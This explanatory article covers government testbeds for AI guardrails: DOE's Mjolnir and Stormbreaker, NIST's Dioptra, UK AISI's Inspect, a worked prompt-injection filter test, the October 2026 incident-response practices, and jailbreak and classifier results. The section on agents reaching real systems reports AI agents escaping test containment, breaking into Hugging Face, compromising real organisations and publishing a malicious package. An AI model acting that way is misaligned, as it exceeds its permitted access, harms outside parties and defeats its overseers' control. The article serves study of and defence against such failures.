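# Government Testbeds for AI Guardrails

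## What guardrails and testbeds are, and how governments came to build them

A government testbed for AI guardrails is a place where a public body attacks the protective measures around an AI system, records which attacks succeed, and tries again after someone has fixed the weaknesses. It does this to find out how well the measures withstand attack before people depend on them.

Suppose an electric utility wants an AI assistant in its control room. The assistant would read alarms and maintenance reports, answer the operators' questions, and perhaps later change equipment settings through the same software the operators use. The vendor promises that the assistant will refuse to explain how to sabotage a substation, ignore hostile instructions hidden in an incoming report, and never open a breaker without a person's approval. The utility has no good way to check these promises. It can't attack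 its own live grid, it may well have no staff who specialize in attacking AI systems, and the vendor has an interest in reporting good test results because it wants the sale. The US Department of Energy built its Mjölnir testbed for customers in roughly this position, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). CESER is the department's office for energy cybersecurity.

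All of the vendor's promises concern guardrails. A guardrail is any measure that keeps an AI system from giving harmful answers or taking harmful actions. Many official documents call it a "safeguard". Developers build some guardrails into the model, the network that produces the answers, by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are added around the model, such as a filter on questions and answers, a limit on which tools the model can use, or a rule that a person must confirm an action first.

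An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a browser, a terminal or a control interface. The utility's assistant becomes an agent once it can change a setting. Guardrails matter more for agents because a bad action may take effect before anyone has read about it, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad answer.

So the utility needs a test of the whole configuration: the model, its instructions, tools and guardrails, and the setting in which it all runs. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), which introduced a second testbed called Stormbreaker, lists similar factors that can change a result, including the wording of users' prompts. Two utilities could connect the same model to different equipment and get different answers about whether it is safe to switch on.

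### Testbeds and things that look like them

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave US policy a definition of a testbed as "a facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". The word "mechanism" matters because it covers testbeds that are not buildings, such as Dioptra, free software that NIST, the US standards agency, released in July 2024 to measure how far certain kinds of attack degrade an AI system. "Replicable" matters more, because testers who can run the same attack on the same set-up before and after a repair have some grounds for crediting the repair with any change in the result.

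The order's definition also mentions functionality, usability and performance, but not safety. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, has a definition that suits guardrails better. It defines a testbed as any platform, facility or environment for assessing "performance, reliability, safety, and security", and lists AI models among the things to assess.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The Department of Energy accepts that benchmarks are useful for like-for-like comparison, but objects that a tester who runs different models through one static set of challenges changes only one of several variables, and so may miss how a system will perform in a changing workplace. Our utility could learn from a benchmark that the assistant refuses nearly all of a few hundred harmful questions. It would learn little about how the assistant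 handles the hidden instruction in the maintenance report, unless the benchmark's designers had included one like it. An attacker would also change approach after a failed first attempt, which a fixed list of questions can't reproduce. A tester can, however, run a benchmark inside a testbed. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme, gives researchers what NIST calls a "sequestered testbed environment" for measuring model performance on a range of tasks and datasets.

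A regulatory sandbox, which is more easily confused with a testbed, is mainly a legal arrangement. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), from the European Parliamentary Research Service, traces the AI version to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. Under the final Act, a sandbox is a controlled framework in which a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, in real conditions where appropriate. The Act's *Measures in Support of Innovation* obliges member states to set up at least one. *Article 57*, a page from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the rule that authorities do not impose administrative fines on participants who follow their guidance, even if they breach the Act.

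People also judge sandboxes and testbeds by different results. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports studies suggesting that sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment in financial technology. A testbed could do neither and still succeed, because its job is to find attacks that work. People also use the terms inconsistently. The same European briefing describes sandboxes emerging as "test beds" in transport, energy and health, while software engineers use "sandbox" to mean a sealed-off part of a computer where a program can do no damage.

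A red team is a group of testers who try to make a system fail as an attacker would. In a red-team exercise, they spend a limited time looking for flaws, write a report and leave. Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment", and a testbed is one such environment. The red team brings the attacks, and the testbed supplies the simulated equipment and keeps the records. Once the vendor has patched the assistant, the utility wants someone to rerun the old attacks, try new ones, and check that the patch hasn't stopped operators from doing their work. The red team's report isn't enough for this, but the testbed still has the equipment and records.

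### Why governments came into it

AI companies test their own guardrails, and private firms will test them for a fee. The first reason for a government to test them as well is that some tests require classified information. For example, scoring a filter meant to stop a model from helping with nuclear weapons involves reading the answers that got through and judging whether they are dangerous or only sound dangerous. The people who can judge that hold security clearances, and they can't share the classified information they rely on with the company. According to the U.S. Senate bill, the world's foremost datasets on strategic weapons belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for the department's AI work, so its sponsors had reason to praise the department,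 but it is hard to name an organisation with better data. The first risk to be assessed under the bill was whether an AI system can generate information "at a given classification level", which nobody could test without access to classified material.

Similarly, in infrastructure, a realistic test of the control-room assistant needs realistic grid data, which a utility may hesitate to give to a vendor.

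Governments also have large computers for this work. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a centre for AI security research, and its *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* describes software that uses the Frontier supercomputer to run many vulnerability scenarios at once. Size alone is a weak argument for government testbeds, since the large AI companies own enormous computers too. A stronger argument is that the department runs machines for every category of information it handles, including classified data, so tests that involve secrets can use large computers.

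(The department uses "testbed" in two senses, which can mislead a reader of its documents. Much of its own account of the seven laboratories is about trying out new chips. The same account says that teams also use the testbeds for red-teaming AI models, and that second use is the one that bears on guardrails.)

The last reason is that a government laboratory has no AI assistant to sell to the utility. The Department of Energy calls its testbeds a "neutral platform", which seems fair as a description of how it treats competing vendors, but the government still has an interest in the outcome. The announcement of Mjölnir presents the testbed as progress on the Genesis Mission, President Trump's programme for AI-accelerated science, and says that the administration's policies encourage the use of AI in the energy grid. A department that wants utilities to adopt AI has a reason to look for guardrails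 that work, and also to look for failures, because a blackout would set adoption back.

### From a 2022 proposal to Executive Order 14110

Before the order, *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) urged the United States to build a federal testbed for AI models that agencies buy and use to serve the public. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published it in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released. Huang's worry, unlike the one behind the order, was that the government had no uniform method or infrastructure for checking whether such systems were secure and robust. Her examples of harm were radicalisation on social media and discrimination in the criminal justice system. She conceded that a standard test for every type of model and every use would be extremely hard to create, but argued that a designated testbed would help researchers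 learn how to construct the tests.

Executive Order 14110 took up testbeds 21 months later, in two places. Section 4.1(a) told the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to help ensure that testing environments "such as testbeds" were available to people building AI. Section 4.1(b) went to the Energy Department and is the more important text here, because it put evaluation tools, testbeds and guardrails into a single instruction. In substance it required the following:

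- Within 270 days, the Secretary of Energy was to develop a plan for the department's AI evaluation tools and testbeds, and to implement it as far as the law and available money allowed.
- The tools and testbeds had to be capable of assessing "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems can do. A testbed that suited only the models of 2023 would not have met the instruction.
- At a minimum, the tools had to evaluate whether AI could generate outputs that may represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats.
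- The department was to do this work solely to guard against those threats, and was also to "develop model guardrails that reduce such risks".
- It was to use existing solutions, and to consult AI companies, academics, civil society and outside evaluators as appropriate.

Section 4.1(b) mentioned guardrails in only half a sentence. It didn't define the word, set a level of performance that a guardrail must reach, or oblige any company to bring its model to a testbed. A neighbouring section did require developers of the most capable models to give the government the results of their red-team tests and describe the measures they had taken in response. The order also counted a model as "dual-use", meaning potentially dangerous, even if users received it with technical safeguards. Its drafters evidently didn't want a guardrail of unknown quality to exempt a model from government scrutiny.

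Procurement, Huang's subject, doesn't appear in section 4.1(b). But NIST's testing centre later agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI on its purchasing platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes the agreement.

The 270-day deadline fell on 26 July 2024, and NIST released Dioptra that day along with draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, in his first week back in office, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* recounts.

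Mjölnir opened in April 2026 and Stormbreaker in July, both under the administration that had revoked the order. The testbeds most likely continued because they had never depended on the order. The Energy Department had run various testbeds for decades, and its *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023) dates the start of its AI work to the early 1960s. The revocation removed an instruction but left the laboratories, machines and staff in place. The guardrails are harder to trace. The announcements of Mjölnir and Stormbreaker describe attacks, measurements and comparisons between models, but neither presents a guardrail that the department itself has built.

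### The main bodies and their changing names

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories do much of the American work that needs secrecy or heavy computing. Lawrence Livermore in California, a nuclear weapons laboratory, developed Mjölnir and Stormbreaker with CESER.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. It houses the government's main centre for testing advanced commercial models, which has had three names in three years. The centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the tasks he gave it, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological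 and chemical risks.

The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. An executive order in late September told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" but kept the old legal definition, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out. The press was using the centre's new name by 12 October, and its test results therefore appear under three names. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre also leads the TRAINS taskforce, which began with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.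 NIST reports that by May 2026 the taskforce's participants came from more than ten agencies.

The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in the same month as the American one. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls it the first publicly backed body of its kind. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation UK AISI. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the government would share those results with its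 allies but could not discuss them in public.

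## How a testbed is built, sealed and run

Every government testbed for guardrails has six parts: a system under test, a simulated setting, a supply of tasks, a scorer, logs and containment. A test of the utility's control-room assistant needs all six, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the result.

The system under test is the assistant as the utility would install it, guardrails included. The Department of Energy names six factors that complicate testing such a system: the underlying model, the system instructions (standing text that tells the model what its job is), the users' prompts, any "skill guidance" on how to do particular jobs, the tools, and the environment in which the system acts. Testers have to record all six, with version numbers, because a vendor can change a model without changing its name. The department's list doesn't include guardrails, so anyone testing them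 has to add them as a seventh factor.

The simulated setting stands in for the control room. The simplest version is a folder of invented alarms and maintenance reports. A better one includes a model of the grid that responds when the assistant opens a breaker, so testers can tell a harmless change of setting from one that would black out a town. Builders often have to use substitute data. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) describes a testbed for privacy protections on genetic data that used DNA from soybeans and dogs, presumably because human DNA is among the most sensitive personal data. A hospital may have only 50 or 100 patients with a given condition, so the team divided its data into unequal shares, some covering about 50 individuals, to better match medical settings.

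The tasks are either legitimate or hostile. Legitimate tasks are the assistant's ordinary work, such as summarising a maintenance report, and the best source is the operators' own records. Hostile tasks come from a red team, a stock of known attacks, or software that generates attacks. Software speeds up the work. Edmon Begoli, who directs the AI security centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that an assessment takes people months. His teams use a tool called Lantern to evaluate attacks more quickly.

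The scorer decides what happened in each task. It can be a program, a person or another AI model. A program is enough to check whether the simulated breaker is open or closed. It should read the breaker's position from the grid model, because the assistant may falsely report that it left the breaker alone. Judging whether an answer about substations would help a saboteur requires an engineer, or a scoring model whose judgements engineers have checked.

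The logs record each prompt, answer and action, along with the configuration at the time. They should also include blocked actions. Otherwise, if the assistant tried to open the breaker and was blocked, it would look well behaved.

Containment is the set of technical barriers that stop the assistant from affecting anything outside the testbed. Builders' most visible mistakes in 2026 were in containment.

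### One test of the control-room assistant

Say the utility wants to connect the assistant to the inbox where contractors send maintenance reports. Anyone who can send a report could hide an instruction in it for the assistant to follow, which security researchers call a prompt injection. The vendor offers a guardrail, a filter that scans each report first and holds back any that contains a hidden instruction.

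The testers start by writing down what they want to measure and how someone will use the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST's draft guidance recommends this first step for automated benchmarks, and it suits a testbed just as well. Here, the testers want to know whether the filter stops hidden instructions without holding back ordinary reports, and the utility will use the answer to decide whether to connect the inbox.

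The testers then freeze the configuration. The vendor hands over one version each of the model, its instructions, its tools and the filter, and agrees not to change them until the test is over. The testers also save the starting state of the simulated grid so they can return to it.

The first run uses the unguarded version, which in this test is the same assistant with the filter switched off. The vendor has also trained the model to refuse certain requests, and that training stays in place, because the question is what the filter adds. (Testers who want to know the worst a model could do need more of its protection removed. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers frequently give NIST's testing centre models with reduced or removed safeguards.)

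The testers give this version a mix of ordinary and hostile reports. A hostile report should look as much like an ordinary one as possible, with the same contractor, equipment and layout, plus one planted instruction to open a breaker. Some ordinary reports should contain legitimate instructions, such as a note to isolate a transformer before inspecting it. Such instructions are common in maintenance reports, and a crude filter might hold back many harmless reports because of them.

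Running the assistant without its filter shows whether the attacks are strong enough to test the filter. If the assistant ignores every planted instruction even then, the attacks are too weak. The run also catches faults that have nothing to do with the filter. The people who prepared NIST's genetic-data testbed found that their models weren't performing exceptionally well even before they added noise, meaning random changes that make it harder to learn about any one individual. Had they tested only with the noise, they might have blamed it for the weak performance. They then chose a level of noise that left accuracy on the training data at 70% or more for all but the smallest share of the data. The utility must similarly choose how many ordinary reports it will let the filter hold back.

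For the second run, the testers return the simulated grid to its starting state, clear whatever the assistant has remembered, switch on the filter and send in the same reports. They run each report several times in both versions, because a model can respond differently to the same text. They then compare the results:

| Report | Filter off | Filter on | What the testers conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
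| Hostile | Breaker opens | Breaker stays closed | The filter probably stopped the attack |
| Hostile | Breaker opens | Breaker opens | The filter failed |
| Hostile | Breaker stays closed | Breaker stays closed | The attack was too weak to test the filter |
| Ordinary | Assistant summarises it correctly | Filter holds it back | The filter obstructs legitimate work |
| Ordinary | Assistant gets it wrong | Assistant gets it wrong | The fault lies outside the filter |

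The table includes "probably" because a closed breaker has several possible explanations. The filter may have held the report back. It may also have let the report through, and the assistant then ignored the instruction or tried to obey it and was stopped by one of the testbed's own barriers. The filter worked only if it held the report back, and the testers need the logs to find out whether it did.

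Next, the testers change one component and run everything again. They might swap in the vendor's newer model or give the assistant a tool for opening attachments. If they did both at once and the breaker opened, they wouldn't know which change caused it. But testing one change at a time is slow. Three models, four sets of instructions and five sets of tools make 60 configurations. Each needs its own pair of runs, and varying the attack adds more. NIST's *Dioptra Overview* refers to a "combinatorial explosion" of testing possibilities across attacks, and software can only partly solve this problem. The testers should therefore cover the configuration that the utility will install and the changes it expects to make soon after.

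The testbed's report gives the question, the exact configurations, the tasks, the outcomes of both runs and the logs of every failure. It also has to list what the test didn't vary. If the test used only plain-text reports, the utility has learned very little about whether the filter works on scanned pages.

### The testbeds now in use

The Department of Energy's testbeds at seven national laboratories include machines for open science, for controlled unclassified information (material that isn't secret but that the government still restricts) and for classified data. The right machine for testing the control-room assistant would depend on how sensitive the test material was. Invented reports could go on an open machine. A real utility's network plans would probably need a controlled one, and attacks based on secret intelligence about a foreign state's hackers would need a classified one.

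Mjölnir is much closer to what the utility wants. Its users upload an AI model and run various adversarial tests on it. According to the Department of Energy, the results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely and to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker compromises it. Users can compare several models to see which is most robust and by how much. A vendor that trained its model to refuse dangerous requests would test that guardrail along with the rest of the model. The inbox filter is separate software, however, and the department mentions only uploading models in its announcement.

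Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and agents, lets users vary much more. The Department of Energy describes two ways of using it. In the first, "configuration transfer", a user changes one or more components, such as prompts, tools or the environment, and measures the effect in a controlled experiment. This is close to the procedure for the filter. A user who can change the tools can presumably also add a guardrail, although the department doesn't mention this.

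In "limit discovery", a user makes a scenario harder until the model fails. For example, the user might ask the assistant to diagnose one fault, then three at once, then three with a faulty sensor. A tester could use the same method on a guardrail by making attacks harder to stop until one succeeds. But a guardrail's limit is less stable than a model's, because attackers may later think of a method that wasn't on the tester's scale of difficulty.

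The department's emphasis on capability fits the programme behind Stormbreaker. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides that programme into defending energy systems against attackers who use AI, using AI to make those systems more secure, and hardening the AI that operates them. Guardrails belong mainly to the hardening work. Stormbreaker's announcement focuses more on how well a model can help defenders or attackers. A utility needs to know that too, but a model's ability to attack a grid doesn't show whether it has good guardrails.

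Idaho National Laboratory plans to test AI for grid operations on real equipment, using a dedicated test grid that handles up to 138 kilovolts. Huffman (2025) describes the plan in *TAIGR*, short for Testing for AI Grid Resilience. One of the project's concerns is that a plausible but wrong recommendation could destabilise the grid with no attacker involved. In August 2025 the test grid was available, but the project's working groups had yet to develop the test procedures. Many vendors at its first workshop acknowledged that they lacked a systematic way to evaluate the risks.

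NIST's Dioptra is software that anyone can install. *Overview of the NCCoE's Dioptra*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre, presents its main attraction as a modular design that lets researchers swap in different datasets, models, evaluation methods, attacks and defences. A tester can therefore add or remove a defence while keeping everything else the same, which is what a guardrail test needs. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* explains that NIST first built Dioptra to measure attacks on models that classify images. The defences it describes are cleaner training data and more robust training. Neither is much like a filter on an agent's inbox, so a tester would have to build that filter. NIST is still extending the software, and its 2026 plans included tests with genomic models. NIST's *dioptra platform* lists developers, buyers and auditors as the intended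 users, and our utility is a buyer.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation measures performance and doesn't test guardrails. Its first three tasks, listed in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. It had results from only one model when it launched in July 2026, but NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) anticipates hundreds of tests. Guardrail testbeds can borrow its practice of sealing the data. Developers submit a model without seeing the test material, so they can't train on it. Tests that attack guardrails need the same protection, because a vendor that has seen the attacks can tune its filter to block only those. NIST's *FAQs* also warn that, with so few tasks, nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new ones.

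UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. A user writes a test as a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model or agent attempts them, and a scorer. Inspect can run an agent's actions inside a sealed-off container, and it logs each step. The user must supply the simulated control room and decide whether to include the guardrail.

| Testbed | Does it test guardrails directly? | Public results |
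|---|---|---|
| Energy Department laboratories | Sometimes, through red-teaming of models | Some, in research papers |
| Mjölnir | Only guardrails inside the uploaded model, judging by the announcement | None in the announcement |
| Stormbreaker | Possibly, but the department doesn't list guardrails as a component | None in the announcement |
| Idaho's test grid | Not yet in August 2025 | None in Huffman's account |
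| Dioptra | Yes, defences are separate components | Up to each user |
| AI Technology Evaluation | No | One model at launch, with a public leaderboard planned |
| Inspect | Yes, if the user includes them | Up to each user |

The utility would have trouble finding the test it needs in this table. The testbeds built for the energy sector concentrate on models and what they can do, while the software with a separate slot for defences doesn't include a control room. None of the announcements includes a measured result for a guardrail. Someone may still have run such a test, since Mjölnir and Stormbreaker were only months old by the autumn of 2026 and a vendor might not want its results published.

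### When agents under test reached real systems

Containment includes keeping information about the tests from getting out. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that NIST looked for companies to host open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for its tests. NIST specified that the hosts should not retain the inference data, meaning what testers put into a model and what comes out. A host that kept the testers' inputs would have a fair idea of what the government considers dangerous.

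The other part is keeping an agent's actions inside the test environment, which AI companies failed to do in 2026. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting difficult cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its products. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the year's incidents, mostly using the companies' own reports. By its account, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines. OpenAI said that its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

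By 26 May, a team inside OpenAI had noticed that some agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June, monitoring detected suspicious activity, but nobody stopped the evaluation. After an outage, responders removed the compromised system and revoked its credentials, but the tests resumed before anyone had put the warning signs together. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. The alarms had worked, but OpenAI lacked a rule about who must stop a test and on what evidence, so better logs would not have prevented the breach.

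Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 test sessions. An outside firm's test environment had a live internet connection because of a misconfiguration, so the models didn't have to break out of it to get online. Their instructions described an offline simulation. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and some compromised real systems while pursuing simulated targets. One fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. In another incident, a model published a malicious package in a public software library. A security vendor and 14 other systems installed it, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga.

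One internal Anthropic model did stop once it recognised that its target was real. The company's review left out some sessions, and one of them contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. Raftari concludes that an audit is only as credible as its coverage. An investigator who finds nothing in the logs has to show that the logs were complete.

Google's Gemini also got into the systems of three real organisations during tests in May by Irregular, an outside firm. Google said that the organisations had been told and that the model stopped in all three cases, though by then it had already got in. Raftari's account has less detail here because he had no technical report from Google, and he treats the cause as provisional.

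Nor is the problem confined to companies. At UK AISI, agents had live internet access in 122 test runs.

In TechRadar, a co-founder of Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party, including the Australian government's Medicare portal and forms at the US State Department. He counts over 80 such incidents in all, but his company sells security and that figure rests on his own reading of laboratory reports, so the disclosed cases are the safer number to use.

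These cases call for different fixes. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, so the company needed stronger barriers and quicker decisions to stop. Anthropic was relying on a barrier that wasn't there, which someone could have discovered before the test began by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. Both companies had deliberately switched off safeguards, as testers do when they run an unguarded version. A guardrail test therefore includes a stage in which the testbed's walls are everyone else's main protection.

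### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The agencies use the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST says the practices draw partly on its own centre's experience of running secure tests of leading models and their safeguards. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA, is particularly concerned about unreleased agents with "reduced safeguards".

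The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green explain in the National Law Review that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The word "uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do. The agencies might count it as a control incident if the control-room assistant opened a breaker because it had decided on its own that this was the quickest way to clear an alarm, but they would not if it was following an instruction hidden in a contractor's report.

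The Mitiga co-founder objects to this exclusion. It does leave a gap for the utility, whose customers lose power whether the agent obeyed an attacker or exceeded its task unprompted. The testbed also has to contain the agent in both cases. But the distinction is useful to someone investigating a test, because the two failures need different repairs.

Two of the ten practices concern preparation. The agencies advise operators to give an agent only the access its task requires, to discard the test machines after a single use where possible, and to limit the agent's network access to a short list of approved addresses, reached through a monitored gateway. Operators should expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently. They should also attack their own controls before relying on them, and start a run only when senior leaders accept the risk. If anyone had done this thoroughly with the environment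 in Anthropic's tests, they would probably have noticed the live connection.

Two more deal with detection. Operators should define in advance what each agent may do, monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and keep the monitoring beyond the agent's reach. The agencies also suggest planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its bounds. They advise treating the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor, because the monitor may itself be an AI model that has to read whatever the agent writes.

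When something goes wrong, operators should preserve the evidence, including the actions that barriers rejected, and shut the agent down. The agencies want the affected run to shut down automatically and similar agents to be paused. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from participants in a NIST workshop that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can react. Automatic shutdown also helps when people do have time, because it removes the temptation to let an expensive test finish. OpenAI, for example, had a month between its first signs of trouble and the suspicious activity of late June.

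The one practice on recovery is the most relevant to testbeds. Before restarting, operators should rebuild the environment from versions they have verified, check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. Testers use the same before-and-after comparison on a guardrail, but here they apply it to the testbed itself. The last three practices concern telling the affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public. An outside party may not know that it was part of a test. According to the TechRadar piece, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there.

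The practices are not binding. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, which could give them some force in contracts and lawsuits.

### What the seal costs

A testbed that followed all this advice would be much safer than the ones that failed in 2026, but less realistic. The real control-room assistant would read a live inbox, look up the weather and fetch the manufacturer's manual for an unfamiliar relay. In a sealed testbed, the testers have to supply recorded copies of these. The copies don't change from hour to hour, and they contain only the surprises that somebody thought to include. A capable model may also notice that it is in a test and behave differently.

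Sealing can also make some tasks impossible. If the manual is on the manufacturer's website and the network list doesn't include that site, the assistant can't finish its job. OpenAI's agents were working on extremely difficult or unsolved tasks, and Raftari argues that an agent in that position needs a permitted way to give up, because continued searching makes it more likely to probe the boundary. A tighter seal may therefore give an agent more reason to probe, unless the testers have checked that every task can be solved with what is inside the testbed, or have told the agent that it can report that it is blocked and stop.

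How much realism is lost by sealing a testbed depends on the guardrail. A filter that reads incoming reports needs realistic reports but no internet access, so little is lost. A rule that the assistant may contact only approved suppliers is harder to test realistically, since the testers have to build convincing versions of both approved and unapproved suppliers. For guardrails on switching equipment, Idaho's test grid is a compromise, because it uses real high-voltage hardware but doesn't supply power to a town.

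The guarded and unguarded versions of the assistant must run under the same containment, which has to be strong enough for the unguarded one. If testers tried to avoid the trade-off by giving the guarded version more freedom because it is less dangerous, the two runs would differ in their setting as well as in the guardrail, and the comparison would no longer isolate the guardrail's effect.

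## Testing guardrails on what a model answers

The utility's vendor promised that the control-room assistant would refuse to explain how to sabotage a substation. A developer can keep such a promise by training the model to refuse, screening questions and answers with separate software, restricting or banning certain users, or keeping dangerous material out of the training data. An operator would find it hard to tell which of these had worked, because all four end with an unhelpful answer. Testers have to know, because each guardrail needs different test equipment and fails in a different way.

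### Training the model to refuse

To train a model to refuse, a developer shows it harmful and harmless requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones. OpenAI also trains its models to reason at length before they answer. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), this helps the models follow OpenAI's policies and resist attempts to get around them.

Testers need to isolate the answering model from the other guardrails, or they may credit its training with a block that another guardrail made. OpenAI tests its models this way. On a set of difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, avoided a forbidden answer 93.4% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the older GPT-5.4. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. To estimate how Sol would behave in ordinary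 use, OpenAI had it write a new final answer to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations, and forecast from the results that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy.

For refusal training, the unguarded version is a model that was never trained to refuse, which developers call a "helpful-only" model. If it also gives only a vague answer about substations, the assistant may lack more precise information. A vendor that licenses its model from another company probably doesn't have this version, so the testers would have to get it from that company.

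Refusal training can fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's guardrails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts when refusal training was its only protection. More capable models aren't reliably better at resisting jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and finds almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). The institute thinks the strength of a model's guardrails depends mostly on how much work the developer put into them.

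### Classifiers that screen questions and answers

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads text and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the text. Anthropic has published more than most developers about how well its classifiers work and their drawbacks.

Anthropic's 2025 system started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. The list for chemical weapons permitted explanations of household chemicals and prohibited help with purifying restricted ones. A helpful-only model then wrote example questions and answers of both kinds, and software translated and paraphrased them to add variety. Anthropic trained two classifiers on the results, including the permitted examples so that the classifiers wouldn't block all of chemistry. The input classifier read the user's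 question. The output classifier scored the answer at every token (a word or part of a word) as the model wrote it, and cut the answer off if the score got too high.

Sharma and colleagues report results from two different systems. The first was a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets past the guardrails across many harmful requests. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests.

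The second system was more practical. It refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with the 14% mentioned above for the same set-up without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, those block rates came from automated tests, not from thousands of hours of attacks by people. So neither system had been shown to be both resistant to determined attackers and acceptable to customers.

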